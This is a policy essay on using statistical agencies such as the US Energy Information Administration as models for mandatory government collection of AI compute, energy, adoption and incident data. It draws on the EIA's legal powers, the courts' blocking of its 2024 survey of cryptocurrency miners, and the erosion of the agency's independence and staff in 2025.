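# Independent statistical agencies as precedents for mandatory AI data collection

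## What statistical agencies do and what AI data governments want

A statistical agency is a government body whose main task is to collect data and publish statistics, without making or enforcing policy. Familiar examples are the offices that publish a country's unemployment rate or population count. Many of these agencies can legally compel companies to report data, including figures they would not willingly show a competitor, such as how much they produced last month or hold in storage. The agency publishes totals and, with some important exceptions, keeps individual companies' answers confidential. Governments now want similar figures about artificial intelligence, and a small number of companies hold most of them. The closest precedent is probably the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency inside the Department of Energy, because it also collects sensitive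 figures from an industry of large and powerful firms.

According to the National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025), the United States has 13 recognised statistical agencies, including the EIA, and three smaller statistical units. The law distinguishes them from other agencies by how they use data. A statistical purpose means describing groups without identifying their members. Nonstatistical purposes include regulating or investigating a particular respondent (the company or other party that answered the survey), and any other use of data that identify a respondent to decide something about that respondent's rights or benefits. In the National Academies' example, a statistical agency may use a family's income to compute the median or the share of families below the poverty line, while a benefits office may use it to decide whether that family gets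 food assistance.

### One refinery report, three readers

Oil refining is a closer example for AI. Operators of every US refinery, working or idle, must file the Energy Information Administration's *Form EIA-810 Monthly Refinery Report* by the 20th of the following month. They report how much crude oil went in, how much of each product came out, what they had in storage at the start and end of the month, and how much distillation capacity was running or idle. The EIA estimates that each report takes about four hours. A refiner that does not file risks a civil penalty of up to $13,273 a day.

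Suppose a refinery reports that a third of its capacity was idle during a month of high petrol prices. A statistician at the EIA checks the number by comparing it with last month's and perhaps phoning the plant, then adds it to the other refineries' figures and publishes the total. A regulator wants to know why the capacity is idle and whether the company broke a rule, and may fine it. An intelligence analyst looks for capability and intent, such as whether the plant could supply jet fuel in a war or whether a foreign owner is deliberately letting it deteriorate, and shares the conclusions secretly with a few officials.

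What companies write in a report also depends on who will read it. A company that expects a fine has a reason to distort its answer, and if it does, the national total is wrong too. An older edition of the National Academies guide lists this among the reasons for having separate statistical agencies, because data series need independence from policy makers and from regulatory or enforcement agencies.

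The example simplifies the real refinery report. The EIA may pass a named company's answers to other federal agencies, which may use them for regulation or law enforcement. The EIA also does not apply disclosure limitation to this survey, meaning methods that prevent people from working out one respondent's figures from published statistics. Other EIA surveys run under CIPSEA (the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act), which restricts data collected under its pledge to statistical purposes. Anyone using the EIA as a model therefore has to choose which survey's rules to follow.

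### How the EIA arose

Before the 1970s, no one in the US government was responsible for tracking how much energy the country had. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Energy Information Administration* (2020), a 1970 study found that eight federal agencies collected fuel and energy data, each for its own purposes. Most of the published figures were between a month and a year late, and one series was two years late. The government relied on what the large oil companies chose to report for much of what it knew about oil.

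Then, in late 1973, Arab oil producers stopped exports to the United States in retaliation for its aid to Israel. The average price of crude oil rose from $3.58 a barrel in 1972 to $9.07 in 1974. Officials were seriously considering petrol rationing but could not say with any authority how large the shortage was. Rumours spread that full tankers were waiting offshore for the price to rise. According to Kemp, a Reuters columnist, Senator Henry Jackson asked in January 1974 whether the crisis was "only a pretext" for raising prices and repealing environmental laws. At least 25 of the 39 permanent congressional committees held hearings on the crisis between 1973 and 1975. S. David Freeman, who ran an energy policy project at the Ford Foundation, told senators that people were "afraid of being taken for suckers" and that the government's estimates came only from the oil industry.

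Some of the oil companies agreed. A Gulf Oil executive testified that the government should have the power to compel reports on operations and inventories, because nothing else would fill the gaps. An Exxon vice president wanted energy figures to be as credible as the official statistics on national output and employment. Both companies were probably acting partly out of self-interest, since a firm that the public accuses of hoarding benefits from figures it did not produce itself.

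In 1974 Congress created the Federal Energy Administration, which could demand records from energy companies and issue subpoenas. But the agency also made energy policy, and members of Congress still doubted that its numbers were objective. So in 1976 Congress set up a separate Office of Energy Information and Analysis inside it, under a professionally qualified director who needed no one's approval for the substance of statistical reports. The office's stated purpose, preserved in the U.S. Code, was to assure "adequate, comparable, accurate, and credible energy information" for government, Congress and the public. The 1977 law that created the Department of Energy turned this office into the EIA. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 7135. Energy Information Administration*, the President appoints the EIA's Administrator with the Senate's consent, and the Administrator runs a single energy data programme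 covering reserves, production, demand and technology.

AI policymakers can learn from the order of these steps. Legal compulsion came first but did not settle the question of trust, and Congress had to pass two more laws to partly separate the statisticians from policy officials. Complaints continued after the EIA was created. In 1979, two years later, Congress published a report on "energy information shortcomings" and that year's petrol shortage.

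The EIA produces a large output with modest resources. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* counted about 60 active surveys and more than 400 reports a year in 2024. Congress gave the agency $135 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as the year before, while its staff fell from 353 full-time equivalents to 246, according to the Energy Information Administration's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The cuts have affected the agency's work. The association's follow-up, *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025), lists delayed reports on uranium and gas storage and a discontinued annual survey of solar panel shipments, and rates the agency's resources as weak. Any proposal for the EIA, or a body like it, to measure a new and technically difficult industry should account for these limits on staff and funding.

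### Four kinds of AI data

Some vocabulary first. Compute is the computing power that companies use to build or run AI, counted either in chips or in arithmetic operations. A training run is the process of building an AI model by adjusting it on data, and its usual measure is the total number of operations it took. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples. Chips and operations connect through simple arithmetic:

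total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds

If 10,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, run at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, they perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. They could spend those days training a model or answering customers' questions, so a count of chips does not show what anyone trained. Refiners report capacity and throughput separately for the same reason. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) tells regulators that the location and ownership of chips are only a limited guide to their use.

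The data that governments might want fall into roughly four kinds, and they differ a good deal in who holds them.

**Chips and data centres.** Chip makers know what they sold and to whom. Data centre operators know what they installed and how heavily it is used. Electricity utilities know each site's peak demand, because operators must report it to get a connection. Little of this reaches the public. *Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026) cites a 2024 review of thirteen major AI data centre operators, which found that only Google had published the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres separately from the rest of the company. Outsiders therefore rely on estimates, which span wide ranges. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centres will use between 6.7 and 12 per cent of US electricity by 2028, up from 4.4 per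 cent. Published figures for a single chatbot query run from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, though part of that spread comes from differences in model and assumed query length. The EIA has begun voluntary pilot surveys of data centres, according to a Department of Energy (2026) letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren.

**Training runs.** The developer knows when a run started, which chips it used and how many operations it took. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider also knows a fair amount, because providers already store technical data on large training runs for billing and for managing their machines (*Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). The provider's records could be very useful for checking a developer's answers. The public mostly has outside researchers' estimates of compute, and even less information on training data. Developers treat their data as a competitive advantage and rarely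 describe them in detail, and *AI Model Registries* (2024) expects major pushback against any rule that requires them to. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the figures collected under mandatory compute reporting would be commercially and strategically sensitive. Some governments already require reporting on training runs above a set number of operations.

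**Business use and job effects.** This kind of data most resembles ordinary statistics, and official bodies already collect some of it. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes the share of businesses that use AI, and the OECD does so for its members with available data. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) draws on both. In these adoption figures, a firm where one employee tried a chatbot and a firm that rebuilt its customer service around one can both count as users. AI providers' usage records contain information about how heavily firms use AI, while employers hold information about hiring. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index that would combine official surveys with providers' records, by sector and region. FedScoop reports that US Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd have introduced the Workforce Transparency Act, which would have the Labor Department, the Bureau of Labor Statistics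 and the Census Bureau set up a process for assembling aggregated data on AI and the workforce.

**Incidents.** When an AI system causes harm, or nearly does, the developer and the business using the system may each hold different logs of what happened. Sometimes only the injured person knows about it. The public learns what companies disclose and what journalists find, so a rising count can mean more harm or just more reporting. Incidents are also less suited to statistical collection than the other kinds of data. A yearly total is useful, but after a serious accident most people want to know whose system it was and whether it is still running, which are questions for a regulator.

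### Proposals for government measurement

The idea that governments should gather such data themselves dates to at least 2021, when Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They argued that AI kept surprising governments because officials learned about it by convening experts now and then. They proposed that governments build permanent infrastructure to measure AI (reduce a particular uncertainty) and monitor it (repeat the measurement to detect changes), much as governments track inflation or road traffic. Governments would test deployed systems for harms such as bias, and would track research progress and the talent, data and compute that go into it. Contractors could do some of the work, but governments would set the objectives and keep the core datasets, partly to build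 up their own technical staff.

Whittlestone and Clark give the example of a 2019 evaluation in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government measurement laboratory, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in performance between demographic groups. They wanted a continuous stream of such results, since companies keep updating their systems after any one audit.

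Unlike the EIA, however, the proposed system would deliberately not compel companies to provide data. In a footnote on tracking deployment, Whittlestone and Clark rule out privileged access to corporate information beyond what "a standard customer could expect to get". For compute, they suggest making estimates from research papers. That works as long as developers publish the relevant details, but it cannot reveal the size of a company's chip fleet or an unannounced training run. They also want to use the same infrastructure to check whether systems comply with regulation and to rank named products by traits such as fairness. Both are nonstatistical uses under the definitions in US law. Whittlestone and Clark make a good case for a government measurement programme, but the programme they propose differs considerably from a statistical agency.

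Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that, if governments did nothing, the information gap between state and industry would widen and private funders would build measurement schemes to suit their own commercial interests. The record so far is mixed. As late as July 2026, *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) still cited a 2024 description of "ecosystem monitoring", the collection of information about the actors, trends and impacts in AI, as an underdeveloped capacity. *The Agentic Economy* combined seven families of sources to measure AI's spread through the economy, because no single dataset was sufficient. The sources included a university index, a consulting firm's survey and an industry federation's robot counts, and Eurostat was the only statistical office among them. Outsiders have filled much of the gap, but several of them are universities or intergovernmental bodies,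 a milder outcome than Whittlestone and Clark feared.

Hardly anyone has explicitly compared AI data collection to the work of a statistical agency. Maksimov, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, comes closest. Maksimov retells the story of the 1973 embargo and asks Congress to have the EIA run a mandatory survey of data centres' electricity consumption, with AI facilities reporting training separately from inference (the running of finished models for users). The survey is meant to help people plan the power grid, so it would give some indication of the scale of AI activity but would not cover the size of individual training runs, business use or incidents. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) suggests Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses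 to answer surveys, as a framework for AI information requests. It also warns that voluntary cooperation depends on goodwill, which may skew which companies provide the most information. Brookings proposes adding AI measures to the products of existing statistical agencies, under an interagency task force. Nobody appears to have proposed a single statistical body for AI modelled on the EIA, so the analogy remains mostly implicit, particularly for compute and training runs.

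The Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, a 2026 Senate bill that the law firm King & Spalding analyses in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, would require frontier developers to give the National Security Agency, an intelligence body, access to their models. The agency would examine the models directly, whereas a statistical agency would collect figures about them.

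## How the law makes companies answer

Refiners fill in the EIA's monthly report because of two laws that Congress passed in May and June 1974, shortly after the oil embargo. The broader law is the Federal Energy Administration Act. Its central provision, titled *Administrator's information-gathering power* in the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who owns or operates business premises and takes part in "any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption". They must provide whatever periodic reports, records and other data the Administrator prescribes, as long as the data relate to the law's purposes.

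Under the same section of the U.S. Code, the Administrator can send a company written questions, set the form and deadline for the answers, and require them under oath. If the company does not reply, the Administrator can subpoena its records and witnesses. If it ignores the subpoena, a court can order it to comply, and disobeying that order is contempt of court. The Administrator can also send inspectors to count fuel stocks and copy records.

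The Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act reaches fewer companies. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting of energy information*, the government can make rules requiring reports from companies that produce, process or refine energy, move it by pipeline, or distribute it above the retail level. But the Code defines energy information broadly, to include corporate structure, costs, prices, capital investment and assets.

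The Secretary of Energy now holds these powers and must delegate the data-gathering ones to the EIA's Administrator, but may keep the right to use them too. A 1976 amendment, also in the U.S. Code, lists what the resulting data system should describe, such as who owns energy resources and how much energy each sector and region consumes.

The words "major energy consumption" matter most for AI. A data centre does not sell fuel, but a large one uses as much electricity as a town, so the EIA can probably make its operator report that use without any new law. A question about the size of a training run would be much harder to justify, because the data have to relate to energy. For training runs, the US government has turned to the Defense Production Act instead.

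### Penalties

The 1974 law set a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation and a fine of up to $5,000 for a wilful one. Each day of refusal counts as a separate violation under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.207.7 Sanctions*. The maximum civil penalty also rises with inflation, and the Department of Energy's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024) raised it to the $13,273 a day that refiners face. It has probably stayed there since, because the White House's Office of Management and Budget cancelled the next adjustment for lack of price data, according to its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

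At that rate, a company that refused for a whole year would owe at most about $4.8 million. That would ruin a small fuel distributor, but a company that spends billions on data centres might well pay it to keep information secret. The EIA also does not impose the penalty alone. The Department of Energy refers cases to the Justice Department and may settle them for less.

An injunction is probably a more serious threat to a very rich company than a fine. The government can ask a court to order the company to file its report, and a company that still refuses is defying a judge. Anyone drafting a similar law for frontier developers should keep this power and probably also tie the fines to revenue.

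### Standard accounts from the largest companies

Congress asked more of the biggest energy firms. The U.S. Code's *Energy Information Administration* section requires the EIA's Administrator to designate "major energy-producing companies" and make each file a financial report at least once a year. Together, these companies must provide a statistically accurate profile of each line of business in the industry. The Administrator should use sampling where possible and keep the burden on small businesses low.

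Congress told the EIA to design a standard reporting format that would make companies comparable. An oil company may drill wells, refine crude, run pipelines and sell petrol, and its ordinary accounts can blend the profits from all of these. The format therefore had to separate revenue, profit, cash flow and investment by line of business, and split operations by energy source and region. The report also had to show what each stage cost, from exploration to marketing, and help analysts judge how competitive each part of the industry was. The EIA had until 1979 to put the format into use, and had to consult the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission so that the report would fit the accounting rules for oil and gas producers as far as possible.

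This may be the part of the EIA's law most worth copying for AI. Frontier developers use their chips for several purposes, and some developers belong to companies that earn most of their money from other businesses. If each developer divided up its compute and spending in its own way, nobody could add the figures together. A standard report would define the categories in advance.

The existing law covers energy-producing companies, so the EIA could not designate a company just for developing AI. But the law's definition of these companies includes anyone who generates or stores electricity, so an AI company that builds its own power plant might already qualify, at least for its energy business.

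### Deciding who has to answer

The agency needs a list of companies, which statisticians call a frame, before it can send out a form. Oil refineries are easy to list because they are few and large. New industries are harder to list, as the EIA found in early 2024 when it tried to survey companies that mine cryptocurrency.

The EIA studied public information about the industry and picked 82 of the larger companies. According to the EIA's *Supporting Statement*, which accompanied its application for approval, each company would file one form covering all its facilities. The EIA planned to correct the list every month as companies reported sites it had missed or misattributed, and to consider exempting firms below a certain size. Because it could not properly define the population of miners, it would publish totals only for the companies on its list, not a national estimate.

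In its *Verified Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024), the Texas Blockchain Council, the mining industry's trade association in Texas, said it was unclear how the EIA had chosen which miners to survey. Riot Platforms, a council member, received a form, but the subsidiary that owned and operated its large mine at Rockdale did not. That is what one would expect from a survey of parent companies, but it shows how easily an agency could count a site twice or miss it.

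AI would make this problem worse. One company may own a data centre building, another may own the chips inside, and a third may rent those chips to train a model. There are few frontier developers, but an agency counting their compute would have to decide which of these companies should report it.

### Paperwork Reduction Act clearance

Even with a legal power and a list of companies, a US agency must consult the public and then get OMB's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act before it can send out its form.

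The agency begins by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, and taking comments for 60 days. It asks whether the data are necessary and useful, whether it has correctly estimated the work of responding, and how it could improve the questions or make them easier to answer. After considering the comments, it sends the form to OMB with a written justification and publishes a second notice giving the public another 30 days to comment. If OMB approves the form, it assigns it a control number.

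An agency may not run a survey without a control number from OMB, and a company facing penalties for ignoring an unnumbered form can use the missing number as a defence. The Texas Blockchain Council's complaint describes this defence as limited to certain enforcement actions. It does not help a company that thinks OMB should not have issued a number. That company has to challenge the approval, usually in court.

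An agency estimates a survey's burden by multiplying the number of companies by the number of forms each must file and the hours each form takes. For the cryptocurrency survey, the EIA assumed that 82 companies would each spend half an hour a month for six months, or 246 hours altogether. It multiplied those hours by $87.36, the average hourly cost of one of its own employees, to get $21,491 for the whole industry. Running the survey would cost the government $193,152. The industry estimate is proportional to the assumed half hour, which nobody outside the agency had a chance to question before approval.

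Ordinary clearance takes at least three months, plus time for drafting and reading comments. A 100-day training run could be nearly over by then. An agency that wants timely figures on AI would therefore need a standing form, cleared in advance, with questions general enough to still apply when the technology changes.

An agency can also seek emergency approval if its head determines that the data are essential to its mission and needed before the normal process could finish. The agency must also show that it cannot reasonably follow that process, for one of a few reasons, such as an unexpected event or the likelihood that normal clearance would cause public harm or disrupt the collection. It still has to take all practicable steps to consult those affected. Emergency approval lasts at most 180 days under the statute and 90 under OMB's regulations.

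### What compulsion adds

The EIA has tried to learn about data centres' energy use through its voluntary survey of commercial buildings. In the supporting statement for the miners' survey, it concluded that approaching facilities directly on a voluntary basis was ineffective, though the statement gives no response rate. The EIA made the new survey compulsory and sent it to companies instead of individual sites. Its experience is a reason to doubt voluntary surveys, but because the EIA made both changes at once, it does not show how much compulsion alone would have helped.

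Evidence from household surveys would not settle the matter either, because companies differ from households in ways that support both sides. When one household among millions refuses, statisticians can partly compensate by giving more weight to similar households that answered, but a large company often has no close substitute. Riot's Rockdale mine could draw at least 700 megawatts, according to the Sierra Club (2024), an environmental group that supported the survey. The Texas grid operator put the total demand of all customers with that kind of usage at 4,479 megawatts in 2023. If Riot had declined to answer, weighting could not have made up for the missing data. Similarly, a refusal from one of the largest AI developers could make a national total nearly worthless.

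Large companies, however, may answer a voluntary survey more readily than households would, at least when the questions are harmless, because they employ people to file government forms and many want to stay on good terms with the agencies. Compulsion probably matters most for questions that a company would rather not answer, and these include much of what governments want to know about AI.

### The 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners

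Bitcoin miners run thousands of specialised computers that compete to solve mathematical puzzles for new coins. In early 2024 the EIA estimated that mining consumed as much as 2.2 per cent of US electricity, but the agency could not find an authoritative source of data.

According to the Texas Blockchain Council, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm about mandatory reporting at a hearing in April 2023. Granholm hoped to start a survey at some point in 2024, and Warren urged her to move faster.

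On 24 January 2024, the EIA's Administrator, Joseph DeCarolis, asked OMB for emergency clearance. In the request, *Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities* (2024), he argued that normal clearance was reasonably likely to cause public harm. The price of Bitcoin had risen by about half in three months, which encouraged more mining, and a cold snap was straining electricity grids across the central United States. He wrote that together these could push up electricity demand and prices, as had happened in Plattsburgh, New York, in 2018. He also conceded that the EIA could not "quantitatively assess the likelihood of public harm".

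OMB approved the survey two days later without changes. Form EIA-862 asked companies for each facility's electricity use and sources, and for the number, age and hash rate of its machines. Hash rate is the number of attempts at the puzzle the machines could make per second. An energy agency was therefore requiring companies to report their computing power, which it justified by saying that hash rate is directly proportional to electricity consumption. The EIA could make a similar argument for asking about AI chips, but only as far as the answers help explain electricity demand.

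The forms reached members of the Texas Blockchain Council around 9 February, with answers due two weeks later, on the 23rd. In a notice published on 9 February, the EIA (2024) gave the public until April to comment on extending the survey for three years. Meanwhile, the EIA had noticed that the form lacked the agency's standard wording on penalties, and its staff filed a correction.

Riot and the Texas Blockchain Council sued on 22 February, a day before the deadline. They argued that the emergency was "contrived" and that the EIA was responding to political pressure. In their view, a cold snap was a poor reason for alarm because Texas miners are among the first customers to cut their consumption when power is scarce. The industry could not expand quickly either, they argued, because a large mine usually takes more than a year to build. They also said that the EIA had not consulted any of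 the affected companies before approval or published notice of its emergency request.

They had also found an obvious error in the dates. OMB's approval ran until 31 July, 189 days after the request, but the statute allowed only 180 days and OMB's own regulations only 90. The mistake had no practical effect in February, because the approval would still have been in force under either limit, but it made the government look careless.

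The next day, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024) barred the government from collecting the data or requiring the plaintiffs and their members to respond, and told it to sequester any answers it already had. DeCarolis had offered that day not to enforce the survey before 25 March. The court found this inadequate because the promise did not bind the other defendants and because miners would still be paying to comply.

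The burden estimate especially hurt the government's case. Its lawyers argued that the burden of complying was trivial because the form took 30 minutes. The miners reported that they had already spent more than 40 hours on it. The court looked at the form and called the EIA's figure "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading". It also found that the miners were likely to win because the facts did not come close to justifying an emergency request. This was a preliminary finding after a single hearing, and the case never reached a final judgment.

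The EIA withdrew the emergency survey on 26 February, and Mancini (2024), a senior OMB official, told the court that the agency would use the ordinary notice-and-comment process instead. The parties settled on 1 March. In the *Notice of Agreement* (2024), the EIA agreed to destroy every answer it had received or might still receive, including those from companies that had not joined the lawsuit. It also agreed to publish a new notice with 60 days for comment and to put any later survey through normal clearance. The government paid the plaintiffs $2,199.45 for their legal costs and admitted no wrongdoing. According to DeCarolis (2024), the EIA also promised to tell all respondents that they no longer had to answer. The agency told Fortune (2024) that it still hoped to work with miners to give the public a clear picture of their energy use.

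The parties settled before the court could consider the case for the survey, which the Sierra Club had made in a proposed brief. Texas had reason to worry about its grid because at least 246 people died in a February 2021 winter storm that caused massive blackouts. Demand from large, flexible customers such as miners had nearly doubled between 2022 and 2023, and the grid operator complained of "limited visibility" into where these customers were and how much electricity they used. Some had also failed to cut back when expected. In 2023, Riot received $71.2 million in credits against its power costs, partly for using less electricity at peak times, and other customers ultimately bore the cost. The Sierra Club called the form "minimally burdensome", with eight substantive questions that a company could answer mostly from its electricity bills and investor reports.

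These are good arguments for collecting the data, but weaker ones for skipping public comment. The EIA planned to gather answers until the end of July and publish them in the second half of the year, too late to help anyone through the cold snap described in its request. If it had begun ordinary clearance on the same day, the first forms might have been delayed until about May. The Sierra Club was more worried about the following winter, and a survey that started in May could still have produced several months of data by then. The EIA's earlier emergency surveys had a clearer purpose. In 1996 it published daily fuel price estimates during a rapid price rise, and after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 it checked whether petrol was available around New York City.

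The survey failed for procedural reasons. The EIA made a weak case for an emergency, did not consult beforehand, and clearly underestimated the burden of completing the form. It could have avoided these problems by starting the ordinary process earlier, although Granholm had said that staff first needed to finish a background report due at the end of 2023. The court did not rule that miners fall outside the 1974 law or that the EIA may not ask about computing equipment, and the settlement left both sides free to argue about any future survey.

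Some of the miners' objections would have applied even if the clearance had been flawless. The EIA promised to protect only contact details and electricity bills, and it reserved the right to publish an individual site's energy use and location where mining was highly concentrated. As with the refinery report, other agencies could also obtain a company's answers for nonstatistical uses. The miners did not oppose all compulsory reporting. The Texas Blockchain Council says the industry helped shape a 2023 Texas law that requires miners with more than 75 megawatts of capacity to register with the grid operator and share certain data.

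## How statistics are kept independent of policy officials

Politicians often decide what the government measures, and Senator Warren did nothing improper when she pressed for a survey of cryptocurrency miners. Problems start when officials can also choose the method, adjust the results or hold them back until after an election. For example, an Energy Secretary who has promised that data centres will not raise household bills has an obvious interest in the statisticians' findings on how much electricity those centres use.

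### What the EIA's law protects

Most of the EIA's independence comes from one short subsection of its 1977 law. Under subsection (d), as printed in the U.S. Code, the Administrator does not need approval from "any other officer or employee of the Department" to collect or analyse information. The Energy Secretary therefore cannot require that a questionnaire or statistical method be submitted for approval. This protection applies only inside the department, so OMB can still review every EIA survey under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

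The rest of the subsection covers publication and is broader. The Administrator needs no approval from anyone in the US government for "the substance of any statistical or forecasting technical reports" before publishing them, so White House staff and other departments cannot veto them, and neither can the Energy Secretary. Protecting forecasts matters because a projection that coal will disappear from the power grid can embarrass a government more than a report of last month's coal output.

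In 2024 the American Statistical Association judged the Energy Information Administration's legal protections of professional autonomy to be the strongest among the 13 principal statistical agencies. It also rated the Department of Energy's support for the agency as strong and listed no threats or vulnerabilities.

But "substance" is a fairly narrow word, and the subsection does not mention the release date, the press conference or how many staff are available to write the report. It also only removes a duty to seek approval, so a nervous Administrator can still legally show the Secretary a draft, cut a chapter or decide not to write the report.

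### What the law leaves open

The President must choose an EIA Administrator who is "specially qualified to manage an energy information system" by background and experience. The same provision sets no fixed term, and the Administrator serves at the President's pleasure, as the American Statistical Association notes. Joseph DeCarolis left when the Biden administration ended in January 2025, and Tristan Abbey was sworn in on 25 September. The EIA therefore had no confirmed head for about eight months, and it lost much of its staff during that time.

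Congress and the Department of Energy control the EIA's budget. In real terms, that budget was 14 per cent smaller in 2024 than in 2009, and Congress sometimes ordered new reports without funding them, as in a 2021 infrastructure law. A 1978 law also lets the Energy Secretary draw on the EIA's "capabilities" for the department's energy research programmes, and other offices in the department can request the EIA's data.

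Subsection (e) still requires a yearly professional audit of the EIA's performance, but it defines the audit only by reference to a section of the 1974 energy law that Congress repealed in December 1995. For three decades, it has been unclear what the audit must involve. Regular outside audits could have documented political pressure or staff shortages, so anyone copying the EIA's law for AI should write out the audit requirement in full.

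### Release dates and the Trust Regulation

Officials who cannot change a number may still gain from choosing when people see it. A bad figure attracts less attention just before a holiday, and a trader who sees oil inventory figures an hour early can make a lot of money. A fixed release time removes that choice and makes any delay obvious. In 2025 the Energy Information Administration published a weekly petroleum report due at 10:30am at 5pm, after markets had closed. Gizmodo's *DOGE Cuts and Borked Code Delay Important Energy Report* attributed the delay to staff cuts and faulty software.

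OMB sets the rules on releases for the whole government, partly through numbered Statistical Policy Directives. Directive No. 1 describes the basic duties of a statistical agency. Directive No. 3 covers the principal economic indicators, such as unemployment and inflation. The EIA's weekly report on natural gas in storage is the only official energy indicator in this group. Directive No. 4 covers the release of other statistics.

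In October 2024 the Office of Management and Budget turned the general duties into a binding rule, *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units*, usually called the Trust Regulation. It applies to all 16 recognised agencies and units, including the EIA. Before each calendar year begins, an agency must publish the release dates of its regular statistics for that year. It may change a date only for special, unforeseen reasons, and must explain the change publicly and tell the chief statistician of the United States.

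The regulation also requires the department above the agency to let it choose its own methods and publish without anyone outside the agency clearing the content. The department must let the agency answer journalists and members of Congress directly, except on matters such as policy, budgets and lawsuits. Departmental staff may not comment publicly on new figures before their release unless the agency's head has designated them to do so.

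The Trust Regulation still appears to be in force. In November 2025, Nancy Potok, a former chief statistician, said there had been no move to withdraw or change it (Wogan 2025, *The Public Trust Rule Turns One*). The Energy Information Administration cites it in its 2027 budget request, and in late August 2026 NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* described it as a current requirement. Departments have until December 2026 to revise any of their rules that hinder their statisticians.

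Enforcement of the rule is weak. Each department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, must review compliance at least every three years, but the first scheduled reviews cannot begin until 10 December 2026, two years after the rule took effect. After a review, the chief statistician publishes the recommendations and tracks progress on them. The regulation calls for standards on what to do about a statistical agency that persistently fails to comply, but its section on compliance sets no penalty for the department. Potok asked what the consequences of ignoring the rule would be. According to Wogan, OMB had withheld money from the inspectors general's joint council, which must write the instructions for these reviews.

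The chief statistician's place in government adds to the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025), the post is in OMB, which is part of the Executive Office of the President. This arrangement may work well when a department pressures its statisticians, but much less well when the White House does.

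Potok thought complaints to Congress from data users were the most effective form of oversight. The EIA benefits from this because oil traders and energy companies notice quickly when a report is late. A new AI statistics office would start with few regular users, and the companies best placed to judge its figures might be happy to see it publish less.

### What happened to the EIA in 2025

The EIA's best-known publication is the *Annual Energy Outlook*, which projects US energy use decades ahead. The 2025 edition's main projection ran to 2050 and was based on the laws in force in December 2024, before President Trump returned to office. ProPublica obtained the contents pages of a 53-page draft commentary and reported on them in *The Latest Trump and DOGE Casualty*. The new administration was promoting fossil fuels, but the draft's highlights included renewables meeting most of the growth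 in electricity demand, coal generation falling close to zero, and the country using less oil and gas.

On 10 March, Angelina LaRose, an assistant administrator, told staff that after talks with its front office, the EIA would not release the commentary "as currently written" or hold a launch event. The agency published the tables and charts with a seven-page note on methods. Emily Schaal, a statistician who worked on the report, said colleagues worried that any commentary "would be seen as ideological". The EIA's spokesperson said that leaders wanted to get the results out sooner, and denied that the agency makes such decisions to avoid pushback. The Department of Energy still attacked the report the day it came out, for showing what it called the "disastrous path" of the Biden years.

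ProPublica did not report that anyone outside the EIA had ordered the cut. If the EIA's leaders made the decision themselves, subsection (d) gave the staff no grounds to object, because it protects an Administrator who wants to publish but doesn't cover one who chooses not to. The Trust Regulation comes closer to giving them grounds, because it requires agencies to publish in a "clear and complete manner". The EIA still published the projections, and readers with enough expertise could work out most of the conclusions from them, but other readers were left without the explanation.

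The staff losses did more lasting damage. In February 2025 the government dismissed about 30 EIA employees who were on probation, though a federal judge later ordered their reinstatement. In April the acting Administrator read out a statement urging staff to accept an offer to resign with temporary pay. *More than 100 employees leave U.S. EIA* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2025) quotes sources who said about 40 per cent took the offers. S&P Global adds that a return-to-office order drove out others and a hiring freeze kept the agency from replacing them. The American Statistical Association estimated that the agency had lost 35 per cent of its staff since fiscal year 2024. The department's staffing figures imply a loss of about 30 per cent, measured from 2025.

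A release calendar makes delays visible, but an agency still needs staff to write the reports. LaRose cancelled the EIA's 2025 *International Energy Outlook* and gave the loss of key staff as the reason. The EIA also moved a monthly report on solar panel shipments from March to May and then to July before taking it off the schedule. It last published its report on petroleum storage capacity in May 2024. According to dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker*, the EIA's website listed the next edition for 30 May 2025, then 30 June 2025, then summer 2026, and the agency marked the report as discontinued in February 2026.

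The EIA's total budget has stayed level, but money has moved from employees to outside services. The agency's budget for salaries and benefits was $71.8 million in fiscal year 2025, and the request for 2027 is $56 million. Over the same period, spending on support services would rise from $52.4 million to $68.5 million, exceeding spending on the agency's own staff. Contractors can run a survey competently, but the Administrator's legal independence does less to protect the statistics if few employees have the expertise to check the contractors' work.

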